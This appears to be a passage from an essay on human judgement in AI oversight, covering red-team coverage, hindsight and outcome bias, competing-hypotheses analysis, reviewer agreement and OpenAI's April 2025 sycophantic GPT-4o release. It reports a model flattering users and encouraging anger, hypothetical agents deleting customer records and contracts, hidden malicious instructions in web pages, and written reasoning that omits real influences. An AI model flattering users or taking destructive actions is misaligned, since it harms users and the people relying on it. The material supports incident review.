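| Open phase before any suggestions | Order untested; some people reported that suggestions narrowed their thinking |
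| Time to pursue leads | A correlation among the 11 practitioners whom Deng and colleagues observed |
| Assignment to neglected cells | Weidinger and colleagues steered topics successfully, but compared separate exercises |
| AI suggestions in the guided phase | Tested with students; more strategies per person, but no independent check of successes |
| Judging by other people who don't know the phase | In STAR, annotators rated only other people's conversations; effect on accuracy untested |
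| Third rater for disagreements | Used in STAR; effect on accuracy unmeasured |
| Predictions before a sample of replies | Untested in red-teaming |

Some evidence also supports showing people where the gaps in a set of test prompts are. In *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024), 18 red-teamers used software that displayed the thinly covered areas. They added 1,218 sentences in sessions that each included about 24 minutes of this work, and different people generally filled different gaps. This is a good result for coverage, but it doesn't show how many of the new prompts would expose a fault.

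Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence. A developer with enough red-teamers could randomly assign half of the teams to start with the open phase and half with the guided one, giving both groups the same total time. The same judges could then compare how many distinct faults each group found and how many cells those faults came from.

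## Incident review: case records and experiments on judging past events

Unlike red-teamers, who look for failures that may not exist, incident reviewers know that something went wrong and have to work out why. They usually learn the outcome before they judge the decisions that led to it. The record may run to thousands of lines and still omit things nobody thought to log. Even with a complete log, reviewers have to infer the cause by asking what would have happened if something had been different.

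Finding a cause is a more intuitive task, by Hammond's criteria, than checking an agent's actions against a written rule, because reviewers have no accepted rule for combining evidence about causes.

Most of the evidence on how well people review past events comes from medicine, intelligence analysis and accident investigation. Few experiments have studied how people review AI incidents, so applying these findings to AI relies mostly on inference.

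### How knowing the outcome changes the evidence

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know it happened. Fischhoff tested it on students in Israel in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper). They read short accounts of real events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event ended. Each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had occurred, so most received false information.

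Students who didn't know the result of the war gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57%, although everyone was told to judge from the same passage. Across all the events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons of this kind, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Students' beliefs about who had won also changed which facts seemed important to them. One sentence in the passage explained that British officers became cautious only after serious setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, a warning among thousands of log entries may look obvious to a reviewer who knows what followed, even though a person watching at the time had little reason to notice it.

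Raising the estimate isn't always a mistake, because an outcome is evidence. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won may reasonably conclude that mountain fighters were stronger than the passage suggested. Fischhoff found stronger evidence of bias in two further experiments, in which people who knew the outcome overestimated how much they would have known without it and how much other people had known. If reviewers can't tell how much the outcome has influenced them, asking them to ignore it probably won't be enough.

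FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failed ones. The successful attempt, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. One of the failed studies, from 2025, concluded that the original work has low replicability. A designer should therefore treat hindsight bias as a real risk but not assume that it will shift every estimate by 11 points.

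### Judging decisions by their results

A reviewer can estimate the risk correctly and still judge a decision too harshly because it turned out badly, which is called outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the exact probabilities the decision-maker had known, to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, an operation could free a patient from pain and add about five years to his life, but it killed 8% of those who had it. The decision to operate scored 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but those seven had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

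Another experiment used gambles, where nobody could suspect the decision-maker of having extra information. In one gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 when told he had won and −6.5 when told he had lost. They even judged people who had refused a gamble more favourably after learning that the gamble would have lost. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and again found outcome bias.

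The severity of an outcome also affects professionals' judgments. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 practising anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases in which patients had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and assigned the versions at random. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points with the opposite change.

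The same could happen with AI. Suppose two companies each give an agent permission to delete files without asking. One agent deletes a test folder and the other deletes customer records. If the companies knew the same things when they granted permission, their decisions were equally good or bad. Reviewers who judge by the severity of the outcome will probably criticise only the second company, and the first may leave its permissions unchanged until its agent deletes something important.

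Outcomes have legitimate uses in a review. Baron and Hershey point out that when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Outcomes across a series of similar decisions also help people estimate risks. And nobody can explain what caused a harm without knowing what the harm was. The bias matters when a reviewer has the relevant facts and still lets the result affect their judgment of whether the decision was reasonable.

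### Training, fact-checking and better questions

Experience doesn't reliably protect investigators from bias. In *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, MacLean and Dror (2023) found that professional investigators were more inclined than students to blame a person instead of the situation. The professionals were also wrongly confident that they were objective. Someone reviewing an AI incident might make a similar mistake by blaming the model's general tendencies and overlooking the tools or instructions it had been given.

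One remedy is to make investigators separate facts from opinions before interpreting them. MacLean and Schael (2026), in *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, gave professionals and students biasing background information and then a witness statement. Some participants sorted the statement's facts from its opinions before judging the case, and others did so afterwards. Those who sorted first mistook fewer opinions for facts, but sorting first did not change how credible they found the witness or what they thought had caused the event.

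Agent records mix fact and opinion too. A log may show that an agent deleted a folder, while the agent describes the folder as "unused" in its summary. Labelling "unused" as the agent's claim is sensible, but MacLean and Schael's result suggests that reviewers may reach the same conclusion about the cause with or without the label.

In medicine, the Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends asking reviewers specific questions about the process of care instead of its result. The advice is plausible, but the piece reports no test of it. Withholding the outcome until reviewers have judged the decision is a more direct remedy, because the outcome can't influence them before they know it.

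### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have tried to improve analysts' judgement by giving them fixed procedures. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA designed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with possible explanations as columns and evidence as rows, then rates how consistent each item is with each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first, however much evidence supports the others. The analyst also checks whether the conclusion depends on only a few items of evidence.

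In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half of the analysts to receive half a day's training in ACH and use it, and let the others work however they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. Bayes' theorem gave the Conda tribe the highest probability (46%), assuming the characteristics were independent. The Dengo tribe, the largest, came second with 31%.

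| Analysts who... | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how informative each item was | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether their conclusion depended on their assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working, where the researchers could tell | 64% | 100% |

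ACH made the analysts' work look more thorough but did not make their answers noticeably more accurate. Neither group did well, given that guessing would have been right 25% of the time. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Sixteen of the 25 analysts in the untrained group drew a table of their own accord, so the experiment mostly compares a prescribed structure with structures the analysts devised themselves, rather than analysis with intuition. Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on evidence against each explanation, as ACH requires.

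Following the rule more faithfully might not have helped, because the rule discards useful information. Suppose a reviewer thinks either a badly worded prompt or a faulty tool caused an agent to fail. Four log entries strongly support the prompt explanation and one strongly contradicts it, which scores −2. No entries support the tool explanation and one mildly contradicts it, which scores −1. ACH ranks the faulty tool first because it doesn't count the four entries that support the prompt explanation.

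ACH also gives no guidance on how common each explanation was to begin with. Suppose that bad prompts caused 80% of similar past incidents and faulty tools caused 20%. The current log contains an error pattern that appears in 30% of prompt incidents and 60% of tool incidents. The pattern points towards the tool, but the prompt is still more likely to be the cause:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.67

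Later experiments have not shown that ACH improves judgement. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates cases with vaguer evidence, including informants of varying reliability. People using ACH were no more logically consistent in their probability judgements than people using no set technique. The experiment did not measure accuracy. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, tested ACH with 191 law students judging a criminal case. The ACH group's estimates of the suspect's guilt did not differ from those of students who had only read about biases, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the table.

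Karvetski and Mandel also describe earlier work in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. Reviewers of agent records could easily make the same mistake. An agent's written reasoning, its final report and a user's complaint may all repeat one mistaken claim, and a reviewer who gives each its own row will count that claim three times.

These results are evidence against ACH's scoring rule more than against structured methods in general. In Dhami's experiment, 92% of analysts using ACH identified all the relevant evidence, compared with 68% of the others. A developer could keep the list of explanations and evidence but drop the score, and have reviewers consider how common each cause is and how strongly the evidence supports it. Nobody appears to have tested this version on AI incidents.

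### Finding what the method looks for

An investigation method also influences which causes investigators consider. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight were based on the assumption that accidents result from complex but linear chains of events, and they generally directed investigators to human, technical, organisational and informational factors. They argue that the causes investigators find reflect these assumptions, and that organisations then fix the specific problems found.

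The argument is plausible, but it rests on an analysis of manuals, not on an experiment in which investigators used different ones. Woodcock, Drury and colleagues developed a way to run such experiments in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies* (2005). Participants investigate a simulated accident and choose what information to request, as real investigators do. An AI developer could build a simulated incident with a known cause, give reviewers different forms and count how many reviewers find the cause with each form.

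If an incident form has fields only for the model, the prompt and the user, reviewers may never ask why the agent could reach a live database from a test machine. Adding a box marked "other" probably won't be enough, because it gives reviewers no guidance on where to look. A better form would also have fields for permissions, tools, monitoring and the decision to deploy the agent.

### OpenAI's sycophancy release

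The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case in which AI overseers' intuition conflicted with measured results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account.

Before each launch, experienced staff talked with the new model at length to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. OpenAI informally called these sessions "vibe checks". Testers became uneasy about the update during these checks, but the company gave more weight to the favourable response from users in the trial.

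OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

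Other factors may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. These factors could have acted together. To find out how much each contributed, OpenAI would have needed to remove them one at a time and measure the change, and its account doesn't report such a test.

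On the day OpenAI published its account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake seemed to be letting automated tests and user trials outweigh the vibe checks. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, promising to give hands-on testing more weight and to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics looked good.

Both judgements came after the outcome was known, so outcome bias may have influenced them. A fairer review would use only what OpenAI knew before launch. The company had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, had added a training signal based on user approval, and had no launch test for sycophancy. The user trial couldn't replace such a test, because people who enjoy flattery will tend to rate a flattering model highly. These facts would have made the decision to launch questionable even if the testers had felt no unease and the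 release had gone well.

The case proves that an update can score well and still have a serious fault, but one correct hunch isn't enough to estimate how often testers' hunches are right. Suppose a developer reviews 50 updates, five of which have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about four of those five. If they also feel uneasy about five of the 45 sound updates, their hunches are right in four of nine cases, or 44%. If they feel uneasy about 20 of the sound updates, their hunches are right in only four of 24 cases, or 17%.

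A developer can test a hunch before deciding whether to act on it. The testers could have collected the replies that bothered them, and colleagues could have turned these into a quick test. Sycophancy is fairly easy to test for once someone suspects it, for instance by having simulated users state false beliefs and counting how often the model agrees. To learn how reliable hunches are, developers could also record every tester's concerns before launch, including concerns about updates that turn out to be fine.

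### Agreement between reviewers

If two reviewers would assign the same incident to different causes, a chart of the most common causes may reflect the reviewers more than the incidents. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports. They agreed more than chance would predict on whether the care was appropriate, whether someone had made an error and whether better monitoring would have helped, though reviewers can do this and still disagree often.

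Simple percentages can also exaggerate agreement. Suppose two reviewers each blame the model for 90 of 100 AI incidents and something else for the other ten. If they chose at random at those rates, they would still agree on about 82% of incidents (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 86%, they have achieved little of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, expresses this as:

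(0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

Comparable measurements for AI incidents are hard to find. The closest evidence in AI oversight comes from tasks such as STAR, where people reached only moderate agreement on whether a single conversation broke a rule. Incident reviewers also have to judge severity and cause, often from longer records, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more. A developer could measure their agreement by having two people classify a sample of incidents separately before discussing them.

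### What to keep for reviewers

Reviewers sometimes disagree because information is missing, and no review method can supply it afterwards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the 2025 proposal that recommended keeping an agent's chain of thought, divides the possible causes of an incident into three groups: the system (such as its training data), its context (such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page) and its cognition (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used.

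Work from 2026 suggests that records should also preserve exactly what the human overseer saw when approving an agent's action. In the reports of damaged files described earlier, people had sometimes approved an action based on a request that didn't explain what the action would do. Developers should also keep the model version, the instructions and a copy of the environment so that reviewers can run the task again. AISI's reviewers could test the faulty-prompt explanation because they had other runs to compare.

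An agent's written reasoning needs particular care because it may show that the agent misread a request, but it can also leave out whatever actually influenced the agent. AISI found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, which is a reason to keep several kinds of evidence.

### A review in four stages

Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a folder of signed contracts after a user tells it to "clear out old drafts". A month earlier, a manager had given the agent permission to delete files without asking. The company wants to know whether giving that permission was reasonable and why the agent deleted the folder.

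The review begins with the manager's decision. A coordinator collects only what the manager knew at the time and gives it to two reviewers who haven't heard about the incident. The coordinator mixes in five similar decisions that caused no trouble, because a reviewer who receives a single file will guess that something went wrong. For each decision, the reviewers say whether it was reasonable and estimate the chance of a serious loss within three months. They can't change these answers later. If everyone in the company already knows about the deletion, the reviewers will have to come from outside.

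The reviewers then learn what happened. Before opening the agent's logs, each writes a list of possible causes. The combined list might include an ambiguous instruction, misleading file names, a faulty search tool, a malicious instruction in a document and a tendency of the model to delete files when unsure. Next to each cause, they note how common it has been in past incidents and what they would expect to find if it were responsible. Writing this down first makes it harder to fit an explanation to whichever log entry looks most striking.

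In the third stage, they read the logs and test the leading explanations. AI reviewers have an advantage over doctors here, because they can often run the same events again. Suppose the agent deletes the contracts in 9 of 20 runs with the original instruction, and in 2 of 20 when the instruction names the folder to clear. The deletion rate falls from 45% to 10%. If the clearer wording never causes a deletion that the original would have avoided, the chance that it would have prevented this particular deletion is:

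1 − 0.10/0.45 = 0.78

That figure is only a rough guide, because 20 runs is a small sample and the copy may differ from the real system. The two remaining deletions also show that the wording can't be the whole explanation. The reviewers would need to test another cause, such as the file names, in the same way.

Each reviewer gives an overall verdict only after that, separately and with a percentage for confidence. "I am 75% confident that clearer wording would have prevented the deletion" is better than "the root cause was probably the prompt", because further runs could show the first statement to be wrong. If the reviewers disagree, the company should keep both verdicts and find out which piece of evidence they read differently.

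Whether the manager was at fault is a separate question from what caused the incident. If the reviewers who didn't know the outcome thought the permission was reasonable, blaming the manager would achieve little. The company should work out what information would have revealed the risk and give it to the next person who approves such a request.
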